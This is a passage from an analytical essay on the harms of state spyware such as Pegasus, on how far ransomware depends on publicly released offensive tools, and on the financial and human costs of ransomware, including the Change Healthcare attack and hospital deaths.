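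This finding is uncomfortable for critics of surveillance because it suggests that, without surveillance, a government already at war with its citizens might kill less selectively rather than kill fewer people. But Gohdes measured internet access, not surveillance itself, and the Syrian government chose where to restrict access, quite possibly because it was about to shell those places. The finding also has little bearing on a country like Poland, where the government was not going to attack Brejza's constituency and the realistic alternative to Pegasus was less surveillance or a conventional wiretap.

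### Fear and self-censorship

Dorota Brejza told the Senate committee, "It was decided to simply destroy our family, at every level." Ebtesam al-Saegh, a Bahraini human rights defender whose iPhone was hacked at least eight times in 2019, said she no longer felt safe at home or in the street. Most of the evidence on psychological injury from spyware is testimony like this, from people willing to speak publicly. They may have suffered more than the average victim, or they may be unusually resilient. The lack of proper measurement is not a reason to treat the injury as minor. Victims often cannot find out who has their photographs, and they have no way to get them back.

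People who were never hacked may also change what they read and say. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to observe because it consists of things people do not do. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) measured one version of it by tracking monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. During that period, in June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views then fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on how the drop is measured, and a rising trend turned downward.

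Penney also looked at other groups of Wikipedia articles, because interest in terrorism might have declined in the summer of 2013 for other reasons. Those groups showed no comparable fall, which makes fear of surveillance a more convincing explanation. The terrorism articles were legal to read and most readers presumably had nothing to hide, so the effect was not limited to people who had done something wrong.

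I would expect spyware to have a smaller effect on the general public and a larger one on a few professions.

Snowden's documents described a system that could collect almost anyone's data, so any reader of an article about car bombs could imagine being noticed. But few people expect a government to infect their phones with Pegasus. Reporters, their sources, opposition politicians and human rights lawyers have much more reason to expect it, and a disproportionate share of the speech that holds governments to account comes from them. Penney studied anonymous readers, not people deciding whether to leak a document, so his percentages cannot be applied to these groups.

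Spyware cannot frighten people into silence until they learn about it, though an undiscovered infection may do other harm. When Apple sends out warnings or Citizen Lab publishes a report, some people who had felt safe learn that they were not, and some of them will probably talk less. That is a downside of disclosure, but victims who don't know they were hacked cannot protect their sources or go to court.

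The longest-run evidence comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers by 1989, a little over 1% of the population. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) tests whether places with more informers were still worse off after German reunification. It compares places on either side of district borders, which were probably similar in other ways. The density of informers could differ sharply across these borders because Stasi offices in different districts followed different recruitment policies. A comparison of all heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

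Years after the Stasi had gone, people in areas where it had had more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, higher unemployment and less self-employment. This is better evidence of cause and effect than most research on surveillance has, but the causal conclusion holds only if neighbouring districts did not differ in other policies with lasting effects.

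The Stasi relied on informers, so East Germans who discovered their files might also learn that a colleague or friend had reported on them, and trust colleagues and friends less as a result. Pegasus exploits flaws in phones, so its victims may come to distrust their phones and the government but not their neighbours. The Stasi also kept up its surveillance for decades, on a far larger scale than any known spyware campaign. The East German results therefore support the general claim that surveillance can damage trust long after it ends, but they can't be used to estimate how a few hundred infections would affect a country's economy.

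### Distorted elections

Spyware could help a governing party in an election in two ways. The party could use it to find a damaging story about an opponent, or raw material for one. The party could also use it to learn what the opposition was planning, and answer an attack before the opposition made it. The second use would leave little trace, because it would be hard for outsiders to tell whether the party had spied on its opponents or had just prepared well.

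Brejza says that the operation wrecked his staff's work and destabilised the campaign, but that he does not know how many votes the campaign lost because of it. He won his own Senate seat. Nationally, PiS took 43.6% of the vote for the lower house, against 27.4% for Brejza's coalition, and hacked messages are very unlikely to account for that 16-point gap. But PiS won 235 of the 460 seats and needed 231 for a majority, so a small effect in a few constituencies could have given it control of the chamber. Nobody has shown that the messages had such an effect, and showing it would be difficult because state television was running many other stories against the opposition at the same time.

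An election can be unfair even if hacking changes no seats. An intruder had access to the phone of one side's campaign manager for six months, and voters saw forged evidence on a channel they paid for. In that sense, this harmed every voter, including those who would have supported PiS anyway.

### What victims can get from the courts

Very few victims have obtained compensation, the name of whoever ordered the hacking, the deletion of the stolen data, or punishment of those responsible. The February 2026 convictions over the hacking of Thanasis Koukakis were the first of their kind in Europe, according to Rijtano, and came almost five years after the spying. The four defendants were connected with the seller, Intellexa, not with the customer, and included Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian. If their appeals fail, they face up to eight years in prison for offences including illegal access to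 computer systems.

In Spain and Hungary, authorities have cited national security to deny victims even basic information about the surveillance. A court brief filed by Access Now (2026) and ten other organisations cites a January 2026 El País report that Israel had blocked a Spanish judicial investigation into Pegasus. Rebecca White of Amnesty's Security Lab calls the experience "double victimization", first by the spyware and then by the failed search for redress.

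The European Parliament proposed remedies for several of these problems in June 2023. It called for an EU fund to cover victims' legal costs, an independent laboratory to examine phones for free, and a requirement that people be told when a state had put them under surveillance. Three years later, "nothing has been done", according to Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the parliamentary inquiry that drew up the proposals. Monroy notes that the inquiry's final report left out a moratorium on spyware, which many members had wanted, after pressure from conservative parties. The recommendations do not bind national governments, and those that use spyware have little reason to accept more scrutiny voluntarily.

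After Poland's government changed, parliament and prosecutors investigated the use of Pegasus. Parliament debated its inquiry's final report on 1 December 2026. Prosecutors have given 44 people victim status, named nine suspects and questioned 236 witnesses, and the inquiry has referred another eleven suspected offences to them. In June, prosecutors charged three CBA officers over the surveillance of a lawyer, allegedly carried out without a court's consent and concealed with false documents (Zielińska, 2026, *Szpiegowali adwokata Pegasusem bez zgody sądu i ukrywali to w dokumentach*). The officers deny the charges. A former national police chief also denies prosecutors' accusation that he neglected his duties over Pegasus (Gazeta.pl, *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny z zarzutami*).

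None of this had produced a conviction by November 2026. A Supreme Court case on whether evidence from Pegasus is lawful has to start again because the judge in charge retired, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy Pegasus jest legalny?* (2026). The investigations also depend on who holds power. Tusk is an alleged victim and the head of the government, and he has called the previous government an "organised criminal group". His opponents can plausibly call the investigations political, which is another reason for prosecutors to rely on forensic evidence and sworn testimony wherever they can.

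Brejza's 200,000 zloty is among the few payments to an individual victim. A court ordered a broadcaster to pay it for publishing his messages. The order did not cover the agency that requested the hacking or the company that sold the hacking tool.

Suing the company is even harder. The El Faro journalists asked a court in California to make NSO delete their data and name its customer. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 as "entirely foreign", but an appeals court revived it. On 30 September 2026 the lower court dismissed it again. The journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in California, but the court held that they had not shown that California had jurisdiction. They intend to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

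WhatsApp, an American company with its own servers to defend, has had more success suing NSO. A judge found NSO liable in late 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive award from about 376 times the compensation to nine times, or $4 million, because US precedent limits that ratio unless the conduct is especially bad. She wrote that courts had not yet seen enough smartphone surveillance cases to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

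The jury's award was more than five times the $31 million that NSO is known to have earned from its WhatsApp tool in 2019. The reduced total of $4.4 million is about 14% of that amount, which a company could treat as a cost of doing business. The money goes to WhatsApp rather than to the roughly 1,400 people whom NSO's customers targeted. Divided among them, it would come to about $3,100 each.

Hamilton's permanent injunction may matter more than the damages. It forbids NSO to target WhatsApp or its users, and NSO had argued that such an order could put it out of business. But it does not bind NSO's customers, who can go on using the technology, or protect Meta's other products. NSO has appealed the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In a reply brief, the latest known step in the case, NSO also asks the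 appeals court to cancel an award of legal fees if it reverses any other part of the judgment, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

WhatsApp has meanwhile tried and failed to enforce the injunction. In June 2026 its owner, Meta, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying Meta had disrupted new attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links, as The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports. Meta's evidence was a statement by one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with features that Meta associates with NSO's testing. Meta would not say exactly how he had found them, because spyware makers could use the details to avoid detection. In October Hamilton ruled that the statement fell short of "clear and convincing evidence" and that WhatsApp had taken a calculated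 risk by withholding so much, according to Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026).

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had already dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information. Hamilton's position is also understandable, since a company accused of contempt must be able to challenge the evidence against it. Courts can keep sensitive evidence from the public, but NSO's lawyers would still need to see enough of it to respond, and Meta would have to trust that nothing the lawyers learned reached the engineers who build Pegasus.

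## How much does cybercrime depend on publicly released tools?

WhatsApp could sue the company that made Pegasus, but a hospital hit by ransomware usually has no such company to sue, because the attackers may have downloaded several of their tools for free from the same websites that security staff use. Critics hold the people who publish hacking tools partly responsible for such attacks. They are right only to the extent that the criminals needed the published tools, which varies a lot from one part of an attack to another.

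### The stages of a ransomware attack

A ransomware gang first has to get into the victim's network. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for its clients, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) how its 2025 ransomware cases began. In 30% of them the gang took over access that other criminals had already gained, in 27% it exploited a software flaw, in 20% it guessed passwords by brute force, and in 10% it logged in with stolen passwords.

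Public code helps criminals most when they break in by exploiting software flaws. *Ransomware Rebounds* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2024) found that every flaw Mandiant saw ransomware gangs exploit for entry in 2023 already had a published exploit or demonstration. Public code helps much less with passwords, because someone who has bought a valid password can simply log in. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 by the security company Sophos, traced 67% to some form of compromised identity and 16% to exploited flaws. Exploits may make up a smaller share at Sophos than at Mandiant because Sophos's clients are mostly small organisations and its cases include attacks other than ransomware.

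Once inside, intruders have to keep their access, gain an administrator's powers, find valuable data, copy it and lock it. Free software probably saves them the most work at this stage. A command-and-control framework lets one person operate many infected computers at once, and writing a good one from scratch takes skill and time. But much of the software intruders use was not made for hacking. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, legitimate and commercially available tools were far more common than malware, and the two found most often were the file archiver RAR and a Windows utility for examining a network's login servers. Nobody proposes to restrict file archivers, so the argument about publishing hacking tools concerns only some of the free software used in an attack.

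The gang then has to frighten the victim into paying, launder the money and share it among people who cannot take each other to court. Hacking tools help little with any of this. The operators of the Kuiper ransomware charge victims 20% more to pay in Bitcoin than in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace, so traceable money is evidently a costly problem for them. Recruitment is difficult too. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports that gangs have begun to vet their partners more carefully after a run of arrests and leaks, and Akira, one of the two most prolific operations of 2025, does not advertise publicly for partners.

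Many other cybercrimes skip the technical stages. A fraudster who persuades an accounts clerk to change a supplier's bank details needs a convincing story, a bank account and perhaps a stolen email password.

### Litvak's map of public code in malware

By 2020, people in computer security had argued for over a decade about whether to publish offensive tools, mostly from personal experience. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) summarises the two positions. Critics say that publication gives attackers capabilities they would otherwise have to pay to develop. Supporters say that it educates defenders, keeps penetration testers up to date and brings new people into a profession that is short of them. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, thought neither side had much evidence, so he set out to measure at least how widely attackers used public code.

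Public code is hard to spot inside malware because developers often copy a small piece of it into a larger program and remove the readable text that would identify it. Litvak therefore looked for the machine instructions themselves. These change with the settings used to turn source code into a working program, so Litvak built each public project under many different settings and searched for the resulting instructions in a database of millions of malware samples, as the conference abstract *The OST map* describes. Intezer had labelled many samples with the group behind them, so a match could connect a public project to a particular gang or government.

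The Daily Swig (2020) reports that Litvak checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports, for a total of 109. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives the total as 129. The difference does not affect the main findings.

Attackers of every kind used public code, from ordinary criminals to state hackers. They most often adopted remote access tools and libraries for memory injection, a way of running a program in a computer's memory without saving it as an ordinary file, which leaves antivirus software less to examine. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving from one computer to the next. Public tools for stealing saved passwords were the one unpopular category. Litvak believed this was because criminals could get better ones on underground forums. If so, the criminal market can supply at least one kind of tool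 without help from security researchers, and closing the public versions would have achieved very little.

Litvak also found that attackers rarely adopted tools that required deeper understanding, even obviously powerful ones. Litvak suggested that researchers make their tools complicated on purpose, or at least leave odd values in the code that defenders can search for. Mimikatz already has one such value. It can forge the tickets that Windows networks use to prove a login, and by default a forged ticket lasts a conspicuously long ten years.

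The complexity finding is the study's best evidence for the critics of publication. An attacker who gives up on a difficult free tool would presumably find it even harder to write one. But the finding has other possible explanations. Complicated tools may do jobs that few criminals need, and the people able to use them may also be able to alter the code until it no longer matches.

The rest of the study shows that attackers use public tools, but not that they depend on them. Turla, a sophisticated hacking group, had for about two years started its intrusions with Metasploit, a free penetration-testing framework. Litvak's explanation was anonymity, since a failed attempt would leave only traces of a program that anybody could have run. Turla could probably have written a replacement. Litvak placed most cybercriminals in a middle tier, able to customise public tools and combine them with their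 own, above a bottom tier who paste in code they barely understand. The bottom tier is the most likely to depend on public tools, but the study's map does not show how many attacks its members carry out, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of cybercrime depends on those tools.

Litvak's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (2020) also describes a steady rise in mentions of open-source tools, counted across thousands of reports from security companies going back to 2015. The rise probably reflects a real increase in use, but some of it may come from companies getting better at identifying the tools.

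### What investigators found in 2025 and 2026

Public tools are still common in recent intrusions. The tool Sophos encountered most was Impacket, a free library for communicating with other machines on a network, whose use rose 83% in a year. Sophos puts Impacket at 36% of "all tools", which could mean 36% of cases or 36% of tool sightings. In the first half of 2026, ransomware gangs still relied on familiar methods of entry and on legitimate programs such as the remote-access tool AnyDesk, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

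Criminals can take up a new tool quickly, as they did with AdaptixC2, a free command-and-control framework that its developers present as software for penetration testers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw attackers infect several systems with it in early May 2025. The Record reports that in August the security company Silent Push found criminals delivering it through CountLoader, a program strongly associated with Russian ransomware gangs. Another investigation found a partner of the Akira gang using it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Utilize AdaptixC2 for Malicious Payload Delivery*. Across 2025, Mandiant found AdaptixC2's backdoor in 5% of ransomware-related intrusions, as often as the ransomware of Qilin, the gang with the most victims listed online that year.

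The 5% figure is rough. Mandiant's annual report puts Akira's ransomware at 15% of ransomware-related intrusions, while Sadayappan and colleagues, using Mandiant's cases from the same year, put it at 30%. The two counts evidently cover different sets of incidents.

It is also unclear whether AdaptixC2 was built for defenders and later adopted by criminals. Silent Push reports that the framework has heavy ties to the Russian criminal underworld, but has no conclusive proof that its most active developer, who uses the name RalfHacker, took part in any crime. If criminals did build it, persuading well-meaning researchers to publish less would not have prevented its release.

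### Cobalt Strike, a closed tool that criminals adopted

Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, sells it only to vetted buyers, yet pirated copies became a favourite of ransomware gangs. Critics of publication cannot blame an open release for that, and the licence did not keep the tool from criminals. But the licence later proved useful, which supporters of publication have to concede. In March 2023 a US federal court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security association to pursue the servers running illegal copies. They seized over 200 internet domains, and the average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down fell to under a week in the United States, according to The Record. The developer of a free framework would have a much weaker legal case, because criminals who download it have not pirated anything.

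Attackers control a victim's computer through Beacon, a component of Cobalt Strike. Mandiant's figures for Beacon cover the years before and after the crackdown. The last column of the table counts posts on leak sites, where gangs name victims who have not paid and publish their data.

| Year | Beacon in all Mandiant investigations | Beacon in Mandiant's ransomware cases | Leak-site posts compared with the year before |
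|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | No figure | No figure |
| 2021 | 28% | Over 50% | No figure |
| 2022 | 15% | 37% | No figure |
| 2023 | 10% | 14% | Up 75% |
| 2024 | 5% | 11% | No figure |
| 2025 | 2% | About 2% | Up almost 50% |

The ransomware percentages up to 2023 cover only cases where the gang used Beacon to keep its access. The later ones may cover slightly more cases, but that difference is much too small to explain the fall.

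Beacon's share of investigations nearly halved between 2021 and 2022, before the court order, so the crackdown cannot have started the decline, though it may well have helped to continue it. Beacon probably also declined because it had become so popular that security products could recognise it. Meanwhile, gangs turned to ordinary remote-access software. TechTarget reports that legitimate tools appeared in 41% of the intrusions Mandiant studied in 2023, up from 23% the year before.

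Other companies mostly agree about the decline. Cobalt Strike barely made Sophos's list of the 35 most common tools. But Recorded Future (2026) still lists Beacon among the malware most often associated with activity after a break-in during the first half of 2026. Recorded Future uses different data, so Beacon may have remained more common among attackers whom Mandiant and Sophos rarely investigate, perhaps state hackers.

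### What happened to crime when tools disappeared

Beacon's decline is the closest thing here to an experiment on whether criminals need a particular tool. Beacon appeared in over half of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2021. If half of those attacks had been impossible without it, ransomware attacks should have fallen by more than a quarter as it nearly disappeared, other things being equal. Instead, Mandiant's ransomware investigations rose by over 20% in 2023, and leak-site posts reached a record in 2025.

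Leak-site posts are a poor measure of crime, as Sadayappan and colleagues warn. Gangs mostly post victims who refuse to pay, so a fall in payments produces more posts from the same number of attacks, and some gangs invent victims or repost old ones. The share of victims who paid fell to a record low at the end of 2025, and nearly half of victims in 2024 restored their systems from backups, compared with 11% in 2022. Gangs have also moved towards smaller organisations. Ransomware would therefore have changed between 2021 and 2025 whatever happened to Beacon, and the number of attacks may have grown much less than the number of posts. Still, if ransomware had depended on Beacon, the tool's near-disappearance would almost certainly have caused a visible drop, and there was none.

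Criminals have also replaced tools and partners that the police took away. In August 2023 an international operation took down Qakbot, a criminal network of infected computers that had supplied access to a ransomware gang called Basta. Mandiant soon saw one of Basta's suppliers distributing a different program, DarkGate, in intrusions that led to the same ransomware. Mandiant also reported that the main group using Basta moved away from readily available tools after the takedown, which suggests that an experienced group can get what it needs elsewhere. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* notes that when the gang LockBit declined, its partners went to work with two other gangs, Akira and Play. These takedowns may have delayed some attacks, but they do not seem to have persuaded many criminals to stop.

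Most of this evidence is about losing one tool while many others remain free. Gangs that gave up Beacon could switch to AdaptixC2 or to Mythic, another framework, without writing their own tools. So Beacon's decline shows that a single tool is easy to replace, but it is weak evidence of how much cybercrime there would be if researchers had never published offensive tools. Beacon also faded over several years, so gangs had plenty of time to adapt. A sudden loss might have stopped more attacks, at least for a few months.

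Gangs are more likely to depend on published exploits, because a gang that cannot find flaws may be unable to write its own. Every flaw that gangs exploited in Mandiant's 2023 cases had public exploit code. This is some evidence of dependence, but researchers tend to write code for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, so some of that code may have been published after the attacks began. Attackers can also work out a flaw by studying the software maker's fix, and by 2025 some ransomware gangs were using zero-days, for which there was probably no public code to copy.

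Sophos found that attackers used a flaw a median of 296.5 days after exploit code for it was published. Publication did not set off an immediate rush of attacks in those cases, and the victims had typically had even longer to install a fix. But the figure comes from only 52 cases, and over two-thirds of them involved the same flaw in SonicWall firewalls, so it would be unwise to generalise from it.

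### Who would miss the free tools

Free tools save criminals money. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, observed years ago that groups were adopting open-source tools instead of developing or buying their own, according to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Increasingly Abuse Open Source Security Tools*. Whether this leads to more attacks depends on how large the saving is compared with the profit from each attack.

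If a framework costs $500,000 to write, a gang with 500 victims, about as many as the Basta gang's leak site claimed according to Mandiant, would spend $1,000 per victim on it. That is trivial beside the average ransom demand, which Sophos put at $1.34 million for 2025. A newcomer who manages only five attacks would spend $100,000 on each, which could easily make the business unattractive. The $500,000 figure is made up but not unreasonable, and at that cost, keeping tools closed would discourage beginners much more than established gangs.

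Beginners, however, could rent or buy tools from someone who had already paid to develop them. Ransomware is available this way, and if Litvak was right, the best password stealers were too. A rented tool would still cost more than a free one, and its owner might turn away customers who seemed careless or might be undercover police. Some people would give up, probably most of them among the less damaging criminals, although an inexperienced attacker can still shut down a small hospital.

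Closing the tools would also hurt defenders. Litvak told The Daily Swig that there was no hard data on the benefits of publication, but two are fairly clear. Penetration testers who cannot afford a commercial licence can use public tools to find weaknesses before criminals do. And when many attackers copy the same code, defenders can search for it. In June 2020 Intezer found malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, by looking for a public memory-injection library. Almost no antivirus product had detected the samples.

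Antivirus software in the Irish health service recognised both Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz six weeks before the ransomware ran. It might have missed a tool written specially for that attack. Attackers can make a well-known tool harder to detect by hiding it inside custom code, as Trend Micro describes, but then they have to do some of the development work that using a public tool would otherwise save them.

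### A rough estimate for ransomware

The share of ransomware attacks attributable to publishing offensive tools is roughly *pq* − *b*. Here *p* is the fraction of attacks that use these tools, *q* is the fraction of those attacks that would not have happened if researchers had always kept the tools closed, and *b* is the number of additional attacks that defenders would have failed to prevent in that case, divided by the number of actual attacks.

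None of these figures comes directly from the data, so any range is a judgement. Litvak's map and the recent casework make it likely that *p* is high, perhaps between 50% and 90%. The ease with which gangs replaced Beacon, Qakbot and LockBit suggests that *q* is low, but it should not be zero, because Litvak found that many attackers avoid difficult tools and some beginners could not afford to pay. If *q* is between 5% and 30%, *pq* is between about 3% and 27%. The defensive benefit *b* could range from negligible to large enough to cancel the whole effect.

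The attributable share of ransomware attacks could therefore reasonably be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 25%, and is probably under 10%. It could be near 25% only if established gangs, and not just beginners, would have had serious trouble finding substitutes. The estimate leaves out attacks that would still have happened without the tools, but more slowly or clumsily, so that defenders might have stopped them before the ransomware ran. Including them would raise the share somewhat. The share should be lower for cybercrime as a whole, because so much fraud involves no hacking tool.

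The estimate compares the present with a world in which nobody had ever published such tools. Releasing one more framework today would usually make much less difference, because criminals already have Impacket, Mimikatz and AdaptixC2. The exception would be a tool that does something valuable that no free or rented tool can yet do.

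## What does mass cybercrime cost in money, services and lives?

Public tools probably account for under a tenth of ransomware attacks, and how much harm they do depends on how much harm ransomware does in total. The FBI's figure for ransomware losses is far too low, for reasons the FBI itself gives, and it excludes the deaths of patients when criminals shut down a hospital's computers. People and companies reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 26% on the year before. Ransomware accounted for $32.3 million of that, or about 0.15%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

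### Reported losses

Fraud made up 85% of the reported total, or $17.7 billion. The largest part was investment fraud, mostly fake cryptocurrency schemes, which alone took $7.2 billion. A scammer typically makes contact through a dating app or a text message, shows the victim invented profits on a fake trading site, and demands "taxes" when the victim tries to withdraw the money. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes with the forced labour of trafficked people. Another $3 billion was lost to business email compromise, which includes the altered bank details described earlier. Very little of this fraud requires a hacking tool, so most of the reported losses would remain even if every open tool were closed.

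The ransomware figure is low partly because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time, wages, damaged equipment and outside help with recovery. Some victims report an attack but no loss, and the total excludes victims who report directly to a local FBI office. The average reported loss across the 3,611 complaints was about $9,000. But the median ransom payment in 2025 was nearly $60,000, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If 28% of the complainants had paid that much, the average would have been almost $17,000 before any other cost. The total can also change sharply from year to year. In 2024 it was just over $12 million from 3,156 complaints, according to Matishak's *FBI*, so reported losses more than doubled while complaints rose by 14%. A few large reports could explain that increase.

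Fraud probably costs more money than ransomware. Even if ransomware's real cost were a hundred times what the FBI recorded, it would be $3.2 billion, less than a fifth of reported fraud losses, and many fraud victims don't report their losses either. However, a single ransomware attack in 2024 cost one company about $3 billion.

### What the gangs collect

Ransomware gangs usually demand cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record, so the analysis firm Chainalysis can estimate their income. That income was roughly flat from 2024 to 2025: Chainalysis's first count was $813 million for 2024 and about $820 million for 2025. The 2024 count later grew to $892 million as the firm identified more payments, and it expects the 2025 count to reach $900 million in the same way, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. *Ransomware Payments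 and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) describes an 8% drop, but that figure compares the first count for 2025 with the revised count for 2024.

Ransomware gangs had to attack more victims to earn this money. Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and the third quarter of 2026 set a new record, although trackers disagree on the number. Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). GuidePoint, a security company that negotiates with gangs for its clients, counted 2,760 victims, and Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). These counts miss many victims who pay, because gangs mainly name those who refuse. If a quarter of victims paid and the gangs listed all the others, GuidePoint's 2,760 would imply about 3,700 victims. However, some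 listings are invented or recycled, which inflates the counts.

Chainalysis puts the share of victims who paid at 79% in 2022, 72% in 2023, 64% in 2024 and under 29% in 2025. Victims' behaviour probably didn't change that much in a single year, and some of the drop may come from many dubious claims by gangs, but the share who paid probably did fall. Trent notes that Verizon found 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of GuidePoint's own clients who paid fell from 50% (nine of 18) in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21% (six of 29) in the third quarter of 2026. With so few clients, this is weak evidence by itself.

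There is no reliable figure for a typical ransom. The average payment reported by GuidePoint rose by a third to $321,000, while the median in a Sophos survey (2026) fell from $1 million to $769,000. Sophos's median is about 13 times Chainalysis's, probably because Sophos surveys larger organisations and Chainalysis's data also include small payments.

### Change Healthcare

Ransoms are a small part of the damage, as the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare shows. Change, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, handled about 15 billion transactions a year between hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers, including bills and checks on whether patients had cover.

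UnitedHealth's chief executive at the time, Andrew Witty, described the attack to Congress in May 2024. On 12 February, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The intruders spent nine days moving through the network and copying data, then set off ransomware belonging to a gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat. The ransomware also locked Change's backups. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the attack from spreading.

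Some pharmacies could no longer work out what insured patients owed, so patients had to pay the full price or wait for their medicine. Hospitals and doctors kept treating people but could not bill for it, so they could run out of cash however good their own security was. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care. In an informal American Medical Association survey, more than half of the practices that replied had used their owners' personal money to cover expenses. UnitedHealth eventually lent providers about $9 billion.

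Witty authorised a ransom of $22 million. ALPHV's operators apparently kept it all and cheated the partner who had carried out the attack. A second gang then demanded money for the same data, which covered about 190 million people. The ransom was equal to 0.7% of UnitedHealth's own costs for 2024, which the company put at about $3.1 billion. Those costs were nearly a hundred times the losses the FBI recorded for all ransomware in 2025.

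The intruders got in with a password rather than a public exploit. The damage spread so widely mainly because much of American health care depended on one company and had no quick substitute.

### Deaths in hospitals

Individual deaths are hard to attribute to ransomware. In 2020, a woman died after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital meant that her ambulance had to take her to another city. News outlets blamed the attack, but German prosecutors concluded that the delay had not been decisive. The link was clearer in 2024, after criminals attacked Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites one confirmed death and 170 cases of harm from cancelled transfusions and operations.

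In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) looked for statistical evidence of deaths from ransomware attacks. They combined a database of ransomware attacks on American health care between 2016 and 2021 with billing records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The database includes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. The number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17 to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks.

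Less treatment does not necessarily lead to more deaths. Neprash told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that American hospitals provide a lot of care that does not improve patients' health, so the study could easily have found no harm.

The researchers could not simply compare patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had left before it. Very ill people stay longer, so anyone still in bed on a given day is likely to be sicker. Even at hospitals that nobody had attacked, the death rate was about 2.8 percentage points higher among such patients before the researchers adjusted for their condition. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, the method Xu used for Chinese counties:

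effect = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

*A* is the in-hospital death rate at attacked hospitals and *C* the rate at comparison hospitals. The subscript 1 marks patients who were still in hospital when the attack began, and 0 marks patients who arrived in the five weeks before it and whose stay had already ended. One comparison group was similar hospitals in the same state but a different local market, chosen so that they would not be taking in diverted patients. The other was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. The method works only if hospitals could not anticipate attacks, and the researchers found no evidence that patient numbers, revenue or deaths in the preceding week predicted when an attack would start.

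Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the death rate among Medicare patients already in hospital by 1.27 percentage points in the first comparison and 1.40 in the second, from a base of about 3.7%. That is an increase of 34 to 38%, or 69 to 76 deaths over the six years, about one a month. These figures imply that about 5,400 of the patients studied were in hospital when an attack began. The statistical uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval for the first comparison of 0.4 to 2.1 points, or about 20 to 115 deaths.

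The result is reasonably robust to leaving out the two largest attacks. The first estimate falls only to 1.15 points, though its confidence interval then just includes zero, and the second comparison still shows a clear effect. The choice of comparison hospitals affects the result more. In an earlier draft, McGlave and colleagues found an increase of 0.77 points in the first comparison, which was not quite significant at the 5% level.

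The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Perhaps some patients who died in hospital during an attack would otherwise have died at home soon afterwards. If so, the attack shortened their lives by days or weeks, not years. Or deaths within 30 days may have risen too, but the rise was harder to detect among the many other deaths in a month. On the other hand, the count leaves out most patients under 65, people with private Medicare plans, and anyone who reached the hospital after the attack started. Total deaths were therefore probably higher than 76, though it would be surprising if they were many times higher.

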